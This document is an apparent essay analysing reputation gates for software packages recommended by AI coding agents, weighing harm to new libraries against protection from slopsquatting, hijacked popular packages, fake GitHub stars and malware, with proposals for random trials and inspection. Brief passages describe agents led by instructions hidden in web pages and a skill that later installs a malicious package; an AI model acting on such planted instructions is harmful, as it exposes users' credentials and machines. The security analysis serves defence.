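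Willison treats what agents recommend unprompted as a separate question, and it is the harder one for new projects. Documentation can help an agent use the invoice library once somebody has named it, but it won't help if the agent never looks for a new library. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong says the choice depends on a mixture of training data, the project's environment, vendors' influence and the user's settings. None of these studies measures how much searching the web changes the agent's choice. Researchers could run Amplifying's requests once with web search on and once with it off, and count how often the agent chooses a library released after the model's training ended.

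A reputation gate excludes more newcomers than incumbents, and it also does more harm to each newcomer it excludes. If Context7 hides an incumbent's documentation, the model can probably still write working code with the library because the library was in its training data. But the agent may have no way to find the invoice library if Context7 hides its documentation.

### How many stars does a package need?

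Anyone can publish on npm or PyPI without a minimum number of stars. Homebrew, a popular service for installing programs on Macs, is more selective about its official catalogue. Its *Package Acceptance Policy* normally requires a GitHub project to have at least 75 stars, 30 forks (other people's copies) or 30 watchers (people who follow its updates). If the author submits the project, the minimums triple to 225 stars, 90 forks or 90 watchers. A repository less than 30 days old normally isn't eligible.

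Suppose the invoice library's author adds a version that people can run as a program on a Mac. The project gained 30 stars in its first eight weeks. If it goes on gaining them at that rate, and has few forks or watchers, it reaches each minimum after this long:

| Gate | Stars needed | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Homebrew, if somebody else submits it | 75 | 20 weeks |
| Homebrew, if the author submits it | 225 | 60 weeks |
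| Upstash's example of a Context7 filter | 1,000 | About 5 years |

The tripled minimum is hardest to meet for authors without a following, who may be the only people willing to submit their work. But it is a reasonable test of whether anyone else wants the program. Each package Homebrew accepts creates lasting work for its maintainers, so they need some way to limit the number. Homebrew also says its catalogue is for installing known software, not discovering new software.

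Homebrew's maintainers can make exceptions for a project that falls short. Without an exception, the project loses a convenient way to reach users, but it can still use a third-party tap, a catalogue outside Homebrew's official ones. This only works if the user or the agent knows about the tap.

Security companies offer tools that can check a package's score before it is installed. Snyk's *The 89% Problem* (2026) describes a package health score out of 100, based on security, popularity, maintenance and community. When a coding agent proposes a new dependency, Snyk's tool can check its score and pause or block the installation until the user approves. The widely used libraries React and lodash score 89 and 86. The package stripe-node has no known security problems but scores only 63, because Snyk rates its popularity as small and its maintenance as inactive.

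Snyk's argument for the score contradicts Twist and colleagues' finding. Snyk warns that models recommend abandoned packages because, unlike human programmers, they don't take popularity into account. Its example is a model that suggested gorilla/sessions, a Go library whose repository had been archived. But gorilla/sessions had once been popular, so the example also fits a model that favors packages that were popular in its training data. Checking whether a package is maintained would catch the problem in either case.

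Snyk estimates that about 6.3 million packages are dormant and that some 600,000 are active but appear in fewer than 0.1% of projects. A package picked at random from these two groups would have about a 9% chance of being active, so low use is a warning sign of abandonment. Recent releases and answered bug reports are much better evidence, and the invoice library's author can supply them in the first month. The library would score far higher if a health score were based mostly on maintenance rather than downloads.

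Ong and Vikati don't describe a star filter or health check in their tests, and neither do Twist and colleagues, so the concentration they found arose without a reputation gate. How much gates add to that concentration depends on how many teams use them and how strictly they set them.

### Are fewer new projects succeeding?

Some very new programs have spread quickly. In the year to November 14, 2026, Codex and Claude Code were the two most frequently installed programs in Homebrew's catalogue of ready-built applications, with 1.31 million and 1.17 million recorded events, according to Homebrew's *Cask Install Events (365 days)* (2026). These events include upgrades and reinstallations, so a program that updates every few days records far more of them than one with the same number of users and two updates a year. The figures show that people will adopt new programs, but because both come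 from famous companies, they don't show that people will adopt one from an unknown developer.

None of the studies of coding agents described here tracks new projects from release to see how many gain users, so they can't show that fewer now succeed. Even with such data, the success rate alone could mislead, because agents make it easy to publish a package. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new packages gained a following in 2023, and 90 of 3,000 did in 2026. The success rate would have fallen from 5% to 3%, but the number of successful packages would have risen by 80%. Researchers would have to separate serious projects from weekend experiments before they could blame agents for the lower rate.

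A quicker test could start with the 1,119 libraries that agents added in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. Researchers could look up each library's age and star count on the day an agent added it, then do the same for libraries that human programmers added to the same projects in the same months. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found coding agents in use at every stage of a project's life, so a larger version could compare young projects with mature ones. If agents chose older and more popular libraries than people did for the same kind of job, that would be direct evidence that agents make it harder for new libraries to gain users.

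## How much protection does a reputation gate give?

A reputation gate is meant to stop malicious packages, and some of the new packages it hides from coding agents are malicious. But malware also reaches people through projects that have been popular for years, and those projects pass the gate.

### Names that invite mistakes

Anyone can publish a package under an unclaimed name, so an attacker can choose one that people are likely to install by accident. *AgentGuard* (2026) gives examples of easily confused names that differ in spelling (colour-string and color-string) or word order (python-nmap and nmap-python), or that are near-synonyms (bz2file and bzip).

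Language models add to the problem by inventing package names. In an attack called slopsquatting, somebody registers an invented name, fills the package with malware and waits for a model to recommend it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages they mentioned against npm and PyPI. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that didn't exist. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so registering just one of these could catch users of several companies' models.

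Attackers don't seem to have exploited this much so far. Over about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the code in most of the others, and some may be honest projects that happen to have the same name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it, which may be a bigger worry.

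The models Churilov tested couldn't look anything up. In *Slopsquatting*, Park tested coding agents from 2025 on ten tasks that had produced many invented package names. The agents invented about half as many names as models working alone. An agent with live search and documentation tools invented even fewer, but still made some up. Checking that a name exists doesn't help once an attacker has registered it.

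A minimum of 1,000 stars would stop nearly all of these packages, but it would also stop the invoice library. A rule about names is much easier on newcomers. PyPI now flags possible look-alikes when somebody creates a project, which shouldn't affect an author who has chosen a distinctive name. The rule has to be narrow, though, because about five million names are taken across the two registries and almost any short name resembles one of them. Of Churilov's 104 names, 54 were one character away from a registered package, and 81 were within two.

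### How many new packages are malicious?

Security companies' totals of malicious packages are hard to use. Sonatype found 454,648 new ones in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* attributes most of the year's total to the last quarter, and largely to one automated campaign. In the first quarter of 2026, Sonatype (2026) found only 21,764. Aguirre, in *Open Source Supply Chain Threats*, counted 1,228 on npm and PyPI in December 2025, during Sonatype's busiest quarter, so the companies must be counting very different things.

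PyPI's own figures give a better idea of the base rate among new packages. PyPI (2025) reported over 130,000 new projects and over 2,000 malware reports for the year. If each report were about a different malicious new project, the base rate would be about 1.5%. The real figure could be lower, because some reports are duplicates, mistakes or about older projects. It could also be higher, because some malicious packages go unreported.

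Researchers' scans don't establish what share of new projects are malicious. The 113 malicious packages that *MalGuard* caught were about 0.2% of uploads, but the number of uploads suggests that many were updates to existing projects. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* describes a scan that found 219 malicious packages among 8,249 new ones, or 2.7%. PyPI normally gets several times that many new projects in three months, so the sample may not be typical.

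If 1.5% of untested packages are malicious, letting one in does more good than harm on average unless a malicious package does more than about 64 times as much harm as a good one does good. A package that steals a company's passwords could easily exceed that. So it can be reasonable to distrust untested packages even though more than 98% of them are probably harmless.

Registries remove most malware quickly. PyPI dealt with 66% of reports within four hours and 92% within a day, though these times are measured from the report, not the upload. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, expects most malicious packages on npm and PyPI to be caught within 24 hours. Most of the protection from an age requirement therefore comes in the first few days, and extending it from a week to a year would stop relatively few more malicious packages.

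The exceptions can last for years. *CHASE* mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. The oldest would have passed almost any age requirement by the time anyone noticed.

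Most malicious newcomers reach few people. The 219 packages in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* had 39,420 downloads in three months, about 180 each. That may be barely more than an unused package gets. *Cargo Sherlock* (2025) found that placeholder packages in the Rust registry averaged 171 downloads in three months, presumably because automated systems copy and scan whatever is published. The baseline on PyPI may differ, but many of the malicious packages' downloads probably harmed no one.

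### Attacks through trusted projects

In early 2026, attackers obtained a credential for publishing LiteLLM, a popular Python library for connecting programs to language models. They released versions that stole passwords and keys. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), those versions got over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. That is three times as many as the 219 malicious newcomers got in three months.

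On March 31, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to send web requests. The attacker had tricked the lead maintainer and taken over his computer, according to the maintainer's account quoted on Openwall (2026). These versions installed software that let the attacker control the victim's machine. Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* reports that the malicious versions were available for about three hours, and that axios has over 100 million downloads a week. That rate implies about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports signs of the attack at several customers, mainly on programmers' computers and in containers, which are sealed environments for running programs.

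A worm can spread this kind of attack by stealing publishing credentials from each victim and using them to infect more packages. One called ChainDrop struck npm in August 2026. Muncaster (2026) reports 400 infected packages in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, while TechRadar reports over 1,300 in *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The two billion in Muncaster's title is how often people normally install those packages each month, so we can't tell from it how many installed the malware.

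In the 2024 XZ Utils case, an attacker planted a backdoor, a hidden way into users' machines, in a compression tool included in most Linux systems. The attacker didn't need to steal an account because they had first won the maintainer's trust. They accepted the dues that Friedman and Resnick describe for newcomers, did useful work for years, and then cheated.

A gate based on age or stars would have admitted all of these projects. It might even have sent more agents to them by hiding the alternatives.

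Attackers compromised 1,654 established npm packages between April 2023 and September 2026, according to Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026). Many belonged to the same few campaigns, so Santos-Grueiro groups them into 33 incidents. In a separate set of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A short wait before installing any new release would therefore avoid most of them, but a minimum age for the project would not.

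### Probability times reach

Expected harm depends on how likely a package is to be malicious and how many people install it if it is. By the rough figures above, a new PyPI package has a 1.5% chance of being malicious and gets 180 downloads if it is, which gives an average of about 2.8 malicious downloads per new package.

A library of LiteLLM's size would match this if it had only a 1 in 43,000 chance of an attack like the one in 2026. The real chance is probably much higher, because the 1,654 packages compromised over three and a half years are about 1 in 2,200 of all packages on npm, and attackers have good reason to prefer popular targets.

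The comparison is very different for someone installing a single package. LiteLLM gets 15 to 20 million installs a week. In a year with one attack of that size, about 1 in 7,500 of those installs would be malicious. For a new package picked at random, the risk is about 1 in 65. The user's risk is therefore over 100 times lower with LiteLLM, even in the year of the attack.

A gate's advice can therefore be good for each installation and still do nothing to prevent the incidents that hurt the most people. The second calculation also overstates the risk of the invoice library, because nobody picks new packages at random. A user who heard about the library from a colleague and checked its spelling has already avoided the most common traps.

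If more agents refuse unknown packages, attackers may also turn to hijacking known ones. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) quotes an executive at the security company ReversingLabs who sees criminals moving from little-used projects to widely used ones. Nobody seems to have measured whether reputation gates have contributed to this shift.

### Six million suspicious stars

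Popularity can also be bought. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024, which contain 326 million stars. Their program looked for two patterns:

- accounts that starred one repository and did almost nothing else
- groups of at least 50 accounts that had starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least half the group starring each repository within a 30-day period

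He et al. found 6.0 million suspected fake stars. Popular projects get some fake stars without asking for them, perhaps because fake accounts star them to look normal. To find apparent campaigns, the researchers therefore counted only repositories that had gained more than 50 fake stars in one month, where fakes made up most of that month's stars and over 10% of the repository's total stars. They found 18,617 such repositories.

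The evidence that these were fakes is indirect but good. GitHub had deleted 90% of the flagged repositories, compared with 5% of a random sample, and the program recognized 81% of those in a malware campaign that other researchers had already exposed. In the worst month, July 2024, about one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a fake-star campaign behind them. Most of the repositories with such campaigns seem to have been short-lived traps that posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

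Buying stars did little to attract real ones. The table shows how a 1% increase in the stars a repository gained in one month was related to the real stars it gained afterwards:

| | Next month | Month after | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more real stars | +0.36% | +0.15% | +0.10% |
| 1% more fake stars | +0.07% | +0.03% | −0.04% |

These are correlations, and maintainers who buy stars may be worse at running a project in other ways. Still, fake stars look like a waste of money for an honest author, and they break GitHub's rules.

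An attacker doesn't need lasting attention to pass a gate. He et al. traced 738 packages in public registries to repositories with fake-star campaigns. A quarter of the packages had at least 1,235 stars, enough to pass the 1,000-star filter Upstash gives as an example, while the honest invoice library has 30. Most of the 738 probably weren't malware. Over 70% had no other package depending on them, so counting dependent packages would have exposed many of them, but a new library would fail that test too.

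People can also buy or hijack an account and get its age and followers with it. The attacker in the axios case published from the lead maintainer's account.

### What each signal can detect

A gatekeeper can look at a package's age, its popularity, its owner or its code:

| Signal | Attacks it can stop | Attacks it misses | Difficulty of faking it | Burden on newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Fresh look-alikes and newly registered invented names | Hijacked projects, long-hidden malware | Low for anyone willing to wait | Falls on all of them, but ends on a known date |
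| Popularity | Nearly all malicious newcomers | Hijacked popular projects | Low for stars, higher for real dependents | Heavy, and may never end |
| Known owner | Copies published by strangers | Stolen accounts, owners who turn malicious | High without the owner's account | Heavy if "known" means famous, light if proof of identity is enough |
| Clean inspection | Malicious code in new and old projects | Disguised code, or code fetched later | Depends on the inspector | Light, apart from false positives |

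*Cargo Sherlock*, which describes a trust score for Rust packages, comes close to isolating the effect of history, though that was not its purpose. To test the score, the researchers copied the 100 most downloaded packages and changed only the name and the author. Most of the copies were rated much riskier than the originals, which the researchers counted as success at detecting look-alikes. But the copies contained the same harmless code, so the difference came from the unfamiliar name and author. An equally good library from an unknown author could be rated similarly risky.

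Knowing the owner gives limited protection. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raises an alarm when a new version of a package comes from an account that has never published that package before. The rule missed all 21 malicious npm releases for which the publisher was known or could be inferred, because the attackers had used the real maintainers' accounts. In other attacks, attackers published 119 malicious versions through the projects' own automated release systems.

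Of the four, only inspecting the code treats unknown and famous authors alike. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on 6,420 malicious npm packages and 7,288 harmless ones. The best tool, which has a language model compare code with reports of past malware, caught 93.8% of the malicious packages and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the harmless ones. It ran on GPT-4.1 mini, so a current model might do better. Several other tools missed a third or more of the malware, and some flagged most of the harmless packages.

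Suppose the best tool did equally well on 10,000 new packages, 1.5% of them malicious:

| | Good | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Tool passes | 9,704 | 9 |
| Tool flags | 146 | 141 |

About half of the flagged packages are harmless, so somebody should review each one before rejecting it. Among those that pass, the risk that a package is malicious falls from 1.5% to about 0.1%. If a reputation gate then refused every newcomer that passed, it would stop nine more malicious packages but turn away 9,704 good ones, more than 1,000 for each malicious package.

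This probably overstates how well inspection works. If attackers disguised their code well enough to cut detection to 24%, for example, 114 malicious packages would pass inspection. The gate would then turn away about 85 good packages for each malicious one it stopped, which could be worth it where the stakes are high. Most attackers don't seem to disguise their code yet, since Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80% of the malicious packages. Inspection can also happen too early. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes an attack in which a skill's own files stay harmless, but the attacker later publishes a malicious version of a package that the skill installs.

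The false-positive rate for newcomers is also uncertain, because all the harmless packages in the comparison were popular. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research in which popular packages produced more false positives than random ones, so the rate for newcomers might be lower than 1.5%. But most of the harmless packages that *MalGuard* flagged were users' test demos, which are also a kind of newcomer.

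None of these studies measures what a reputation gate adds once somebody has inspected the code. Researchers could run a good scanner on every new package and update for a few months, then apply several star and age minimums to the releases that passed. A year later, they could count the malicious releases each minimum would have stopped and the useful new projects it would have hidden. Upstash and other companies that offer trust scores could do the same with their own records.

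## Does giving newcomers a trial help, and what does it cost?

A gatekeeper can count the malicious packages it admits by mistake but not the good ones it refuses, because nobody uses the refused packages and finds out that they were good. The gatekeeper's records look the same whether 5% or 95% of the refused newcomers are malicious.

A gatekeeper can find out how often it is wrong about newcomers by admitting a few of them at random. This is a form of exploration, which means deliberately showing or using little-known items to learn how good they are. The newcomers also gain some users and the start of a record. The choice has to be random, because if the gatekeeper tries only the projects whose authors complain, it learns only about those projects.

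### Two percent of a million requests

Suppose agents make a million requests a month, and the gate sends 2% of them to newcomers it would normally refuse. That makes 20,000 trials, or 200 each for 100 newcomers. If five of the 100 prove harmful, about 95% of the gate's refusals are false positives. With only 100 newcomers in the sample, the true share of harmful ones could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. Even so, if the admission threshold is 10%, as in the earlier example, the gate is probably refusing newcomers it should admit.

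The five harmful newcomers get 200 trials each, so they receive 1,000 requests. If the gatekeeper inspects every newcomer first and catches 90% of the harmful ones, the expected number falls to about 100. Releasing the trials in batches can reduce the number further. If each newcomer starts with 10 trials and any harm shows up within those 10, harmful newcomers receive 50 requests without inspection and about five with it. Batches don't help against a package that is harmless at first or steals passwords without anyone noticing.

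Another, more ordinary problem is that most newcomers won't be as good as the incumbent. Suppose the requests cover 100 kinds of job, with one newcomer for each, and that newcomers fail 20% of the time on average while incumbents fail 10% of the time. The trials then cause 2,000 extra failures. But if ten of the newcomers fail only 5% of the time, and each takes over the 10,000 monthly requests for its job, they prevent 5,000 failures each month afterward. Trials can therefore reduce failures overall even if nine newcomers in ten are no better than the incumbent, as long as the gatekeeper acts on the results.

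Two hundred trials give a fair idea of how useful a library is, but a library that corrupts one invoice in a thousand would still have an 82% chance of passing them all.

### Random places in a ranking

*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* describes how a search engine could run such trials. It puts all the pages that no user has visited yet into a pool and shuffles them. For each place in the results, it randomly chooses whether to take the next page from the pool or from the usual popularity ranking. The researchers recommend a 10% chance of using the pool, starting from the first or second place. Starting from the second leaves the top result unchanged, which protects searches with one obvious answer, such as the name of a university.

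They tried a cruder version on a website of jokes and quotations with 962 volunteers. One group saw 1,000 items ranked by their number of "funny" votes. The other group saw a list ranked the same way by its own votes, but with all the unviewed items inserted in random order from 21st place down. Items expired after at most 30 days, and new ones of the same quality replaced them. Over the last 15 days of the 45-day experiment, the share of votes that were "funny" was about 60% higher in the group with the randomly placed items.

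That is a large gain for such a small change, since by the study's formula 21st place gets about one visit for every 96 that first place gets. But the result is less certain than one would expect from the number of volunteers, because everyone in a group shared one ranking. The experiment therefore compared only two markets, and Music Lab showed that chance alone can make identical markets turn out differently.

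In the researchers' simulations, some randomness also helped under a wide range of conditions. It made little difference when the average page had 1,000 visits a day, because people found the good pages anyway. It helped most when there were many pages and few visits, which is also the situation of most new packages.

Airbnb has tried something similar with real customers, ranking new listings higher than its model would have placed them (*Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, 2020). It adjusted the boost until total bookings were the same as without it. New listings then appeared on the first page of results 8.5% more often, so a modest trial doesn't have to reduce the platform's sales.

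The team still found it hard to decide how large the boost should be, because they could accurately measure the immediate harm to search results but not the long-term benefit of having more good listings. They also point out that there is little reason to try new listings when plenty of good ones are vacant. A gatekeeper who already has a decent library for every job may likewise see little reason to try new ones.

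### What a trial changes for the newcomer

The November 2026 simulation in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* follows new authors for two years. Readers choose papers from a ranked list, and the recognition a paper gets from them raises its author's rank. With exploration switched on, 10% of reading goes to the 30 least-read papers. In the table, a paper counts as seen if it gets at least five reads in its first eight weeks.

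| Type of newcomer | Chance that a paper is seen, without → with exploration | Weeks to reach the median rank, without → with exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 54% → 86% | 14 → 10 |
| Good, in a poorly connected field | 20% → 51% | 22 → 14 |
| Average | 5% → 51% | Over 104 → at least 92 |
| Good, but ahead of their time | 15% → 59% | 71 → 72 |

Exploration shortened the wait for good newcomers but hardly changed their final rank. Excellent authors finished around the 94th percentile without it and the 95th with it. This may understate the benefit, because the simulated authors keep publishing however long they wait, while real authors might give up.

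The authors in the last row gained readers but didn't save any time, because for the first year most readers in the model can't recognize how good the papers are. A trial is useful only if the people or agents who try something can judge it.

The starting rank mattered much more to how soon newcomers reached the median. When they started at the median instead of near the 27th percentile, all the types in the table except the average one reached it within six weeks. But a higher starting rank encourages whitewashing. Even with the lower starting rank, 23% of honest authors would have ranked higher under a new identity, and about half would have with the higher one.

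Exploration avoids most of this problem because it favors little-read papers, no matter who wrote them. Average authors with a long history benefited about as much as average newcomers, so an established author has little reason to return under a new name. In the same way, a gatekeeper could give trials to little-used packages, no matter how old the account is.

The simulation also tried audits, which compete with trials for readers' limited time, to check whether criticized papers deserved the criticism. Audits that took up 15% of all reading settled more of the criticisms but left 81% unsettled. The correlation between authors' ranks and their true quality fell from 0.85 to 0.73, and an average newcomer's chance of having a paper seen fell from 51% to 30%. All the data are synthetic, and the simulation didn't include fake newcomers trying to capture the places reserved for exploration.

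### What happens when cheats use the free slot

BitTorrent, a system in which people download a file by exchanging pieces of it, has given strangers a trial since its early days. Cohen (2003), in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, explains that each computer normally uploads to four others at a time and favors those that send it data fastest. Under that rule alone, a computer couldn't find out whether an unused connection would be better than its current ones, so Cohen reserved one upload slot for a computer that gets data regardless of what it has sent. This also helps a computer that has just joined and has nothing to send get started. The slot moves to a different computer every 30 seconds, which is long enough for the recipient to start sending data back.

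*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a file-sharing reputation system that also gives newcomers a chance. EigenTrust assigns every computer a trust value based on its history of uploads. If everyone downloaded from the most trusted computer, it would soon be overloaded and new ones would never build a record. The system therefore has a 10% chance of choosing a computer with no trust. Some of those computers will be malicious, because the system can't distinguish them from honest newcomers.

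BitTorrent's free slot was easy to exploit. In *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, Sirivianos, Park and colleagues wrote a version of the program that never uploaded anything. It asked for new addresses every 15 seconds and connected to every computer it found, which gave it many more chances at a free slot. It was faster than the honest version in 12 of 15 public downloads, although the researchers tried each download only once. Part of its advantage came instead from finding more computers that already had the whole file and would upload to anyone.

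They then ran private tests in which about 300 computers downloaded the same file:

| Share of free riders | Average time for honest computers | Average time for free riders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 741 seconds | – |
| 10% | 872 seconds | 823 seconds |
| 40% | 1,290 seconds | 1,299 seconds |
| 60% | 1,581 seconds | 1,720 seconds |

When 10% of the computers were free riders, honest computers took 18% longer than when there were none. Free riding stopped helping the free riders when they made up about 40% of the computers, but by then all the computers were much slower.

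Each computer gave away little, but a free rider could collect from all of them. Agents' gatekeepers would have the same weakness if each ran its own trials without sharing the results, because a harmful package that failed one company's trial could be submitted to another.

Attackers can also flood a trial with fake newcomers. In the million-request example, suppose an attacker adds 900 harmful packages to the original 100 newcomers. Keeping the total at 20,000 trials limits users' exposure, but each newcomer gets only 20 trials, and harmful packages take up about 18,000 of the total. If the gatekeeper still gives every newcomer 200, honest newcomers aren't crowded out, but trials grow to a fifth of all requests, and about 181,000 of them go to harmful packages.

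Inspection helps with both problems. If it catches 90% of the harmful packages and the gatekeeper keeps the total number of trials fixed, each honest newcomer gets about 108 trials and harmful packages get just under half of all trials. But if the attacker's 900 packages contain the same code, the inspector will probably catch nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them.

### Who should pay for the first try?

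The first customer of an unknown business takes a risk, and later customers benefit from the review. Dendorfer and Seibel (2024), in *The Cost of the Cold-Start Problem on Airbnb*, show why the early reviews are worth the most. In their simple model, customers expect a new product to succeed with probability

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

A good review adds 1 to *a*, and a bad one adds 1 to *b*. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, customers initially expect an 80% success rate. A good first review would raise this to 83%, and a bad one would lower it to 67%. After 40 good reviews and 10 bad ones, customers still expect 80%, but the next review can only move the figure to 80.4% or 78.6%. The first customer therefore provides much more information than the fifty-first, but gets nothing extra for it.

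Paying customers to write reviews doesn't solve this. Airbnb tried it in an experiment that *More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes. New listings got reviews faster, but this had little effect on how well they did. Many could get bookings without any reviews, so they had several chances to earn one anyway. Paying for reviews can't help a listing that nobody books. The paper suggests helping new sellers get bookings by subsidizing first sales, ranking new sellers higher, or hiring "mystery shoppers" to try them out.

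Most customers seem willing to try a less appealing option if it is cheaper. In a survey for *Learning User Preferences to Incentivize Exploration in the Sharing Economy* (2017), 80% of respondents would have accepted the apartment they liked less for a discount, which averaged $27.90 a night. Someone whose agent tries a new library gets no discount and may not know there was a trial.

Dendorfer and Seibel fitted a fuller model to Airbnb listings in Manhattan and worked out which prices would be best for guests, hosts and Airbnb combined. In their October 2024 draft, those prices are 16.6% lower for listings with at most one review and 9.7% higher for those with more than 15. This sends more guests to new listings, so people learn about them faster. Vellodi's limit on incumbents' reviews has a similar purpose. The total gain is almost $340,000 a month, or more than 8% of hosts' revenue. Guests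 get most of it, while hosts as a group lose more than 8% of their surplus. Lowering prices only for listings with no reviews helps much less, because fewer people then become hosts.

The newest abstract of the paper, which Seibel has posted online, describes a different policy and draws a more cautious conclusion. If Airbnb reduces its fee for new listings, total welfare rises, but guests don't learn about new listings any faster. If hosts pay for the reduction, guests learn faster, which makes them up to 5% better off and accounts for most of the total gain. So a subsidy can be worthwhile without solving the cold start problem. Host funding may speed up learning because new hosts need a price advantage over established ones, and a fee cut gives them a larger one when established hosts help pay for it.

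These results come from a model, because Airbnb didn't make the changes. Dendorfer and Seibel know of only one earlier empirical study of the cold start problem, Pallais's 2014 experiment in a labor market.

### Why a stricter badge can help newcomers

eBay changed its rules in a way that helped newcomers without giving them a trial at all. In 2009, it replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge that was harder to get. Sellers now needed at least 100 sales worth $3,000 in total over the past year, along with very few low ratings or complaints. No newcomer could meet these conditions, so the change looks like bad news for them.

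*Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2018) compared 400 categories of goods, some of which lost many more badges than others. Where the share of sellers with a badge fell by 10% more, the number of new sellers rose by 3% more over the first three to six months. After that, the increase was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The average quality of new sellers also rose, and that effect lasted.

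The reason is that a stricter badge raises what buyers expect of sellers without one. Suppose there are equal numbers of sellers with quality 9, 6 and 3. If the badge goes to the 9s and 6s, buyers know that a seller without it is a 3. If it goes only to the 9s, sellers without it average 4.5. A newcomer has no badge in either case, but buyers expect more from it when the badge is stricter.

This attracts bad sellers as well as good ones. Excellent sellers have more to gain from entering because the badge they may earn is worth more, and bad sellers can be mistaken for better ones. Hui and colleagues found that larger shares of the new sellers were in the top and bottom fifths for quality.

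The result doesn't justify a stricter minimum score. The badge moved sellers up in eBay's search results, but sellers without it could still trade. If an administrator limits agents to verified libraries, making verification harder excludes more newcomers, whatever people think of them. A strict badge helps newcomers only if agents are free to choose a library without it.

### Cheap trials and misleading ratings

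A discount can also give a seller a reputation it doesn't deserve. In *Harvesting Ratings*, customers rate a purchase by whether it was good value. Say a night in a good apartment is worth $100 to a guest and a night in a poor one is worth $60. If the good newcomer charges $80 and the poor one $40, guests of both gain $20 and leave equally good ratings. Later guests see the ratings but not the prices that earlier guests paid, so they can't tell the two apart. If the poor newcomer had also charged $80, its guests would have lost $20 each, and some would have left bad ratings.

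When enough poor newcomers do this, buyers stop trusting newcomers' good ratings, and good newcomers may decide not to enter. Making it easier to leave a rating can make things worse, because a discount then brings a seller more good ratings. The paper suggests showing the price each reviewer paid and discouraging very large discounts for new sellers.

Dendorfer and Seibel reach nearly the opposite conclusion about low prices for newcomers, because new firms in their simple model don't know how good their own product is and so can't use a discount to hide a bad one. In *Harvesting Ratings*, firms do know. An honest programmer may not know how well the invoice library will handle strangers' invoices, but someone who publishes malware knows what it does.

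A free library cannot cut its price to improve its trial score, and a low price would do little to change the result of a test that counts correctly read invoices. But a malicious package can also read invoices correctly, so a good trial score should not count as evidence that a package is safe.

### Trials for pages and trials for code

Showing new pages at random places in search results suits low-stakes reading, such as a page about styling buttons, because the search engine can rank a page lower if it turns out to be wrong. An agent can reduce the risk further by comparing the new page with an established one. Even reading is low-stakes only if the agent can't act on instructions hidden in the page.

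Running unknown code is different because a single trial can do permanent damage. If each of the 100 requests that still reached harmful newcomers after inspection wasted a minute of somebody's time, the total would be less than two hours, but if each exposed passwords and cost a company $10,000 to put right, the total would be $1 million. Stopping the trial afterwards wouldn't make the passwords secret again. Discounts and ranking boosts don't make the code safer, so they should come only after inspection and with tight limits on what the code can do.

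A mystery-shopper test suits packages better. A gatekeeper could install the invoice library on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords, give it 200 invented invoices with known answers, and publish how many it read correctly. This would test the library's usefulness without putting any user at risk, although some malware can detect a test and do nothing harmful until it runs elsewhere.

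A gatekeeper can also audit its refusals without letting anybody use the packages. Each month, it could have experts closely examine 100 refused packages chosen at random, then publish the share they found harmless. The experts would miss some well-hidden malware, but the gatekeeper would have an estimate of how often its refusals are wrong. The refused projects would gain users only if the gatekeeper also admitted those that passed and changed whatever rule had kept them out.

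## What can stand in for a track record?

A newcomer with no track record may be able to offer a gatekeeper a recommendation, something it would lose if it misbehaved, or evidence about the work itself. The gatekeeper can also limit the damage a newcomer could do, so that it matters less who the newcomer is.

| Substitute | What it tells the gatekeeper | Cost to a newcomer | How people can abuse it |
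|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Somebody with standing trusts the author | Little, for those with contacts | Friends endorse each other |
| Fee or deposit | The author will risk money | Money up front | Rich cheats pay it |
| One identity per person | The author can't easily start again | An identity check | Cheats borrow or buy identities |
| Publisher certification | The outlet has proper editorial procedures | Paperwork, perhaps an audit | The outlet ignores its own procedures |
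| Provenance | Which source code a package came from | Some setup | Attackers label malware accurately |
| Inspection and monitoring | What the work contains or does | False alarms, some privacy | Attackers disguise their code |
| Restricted permissions | Nothing, but they limit damage | Some features need a user's approval | Attackers use the access that remains |
| Waiting period | Nothing, but it gives others time to look | A few days | Malware stays dormant |

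### Borrowing a sponsor's standing

Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, propose a system called RepuLink, in which members endorse each other and also rate their dealings. A new member starts with a reputation of

(1 − α) × (*E*₁*R*₁ + *E*₂*R*₂ + …)

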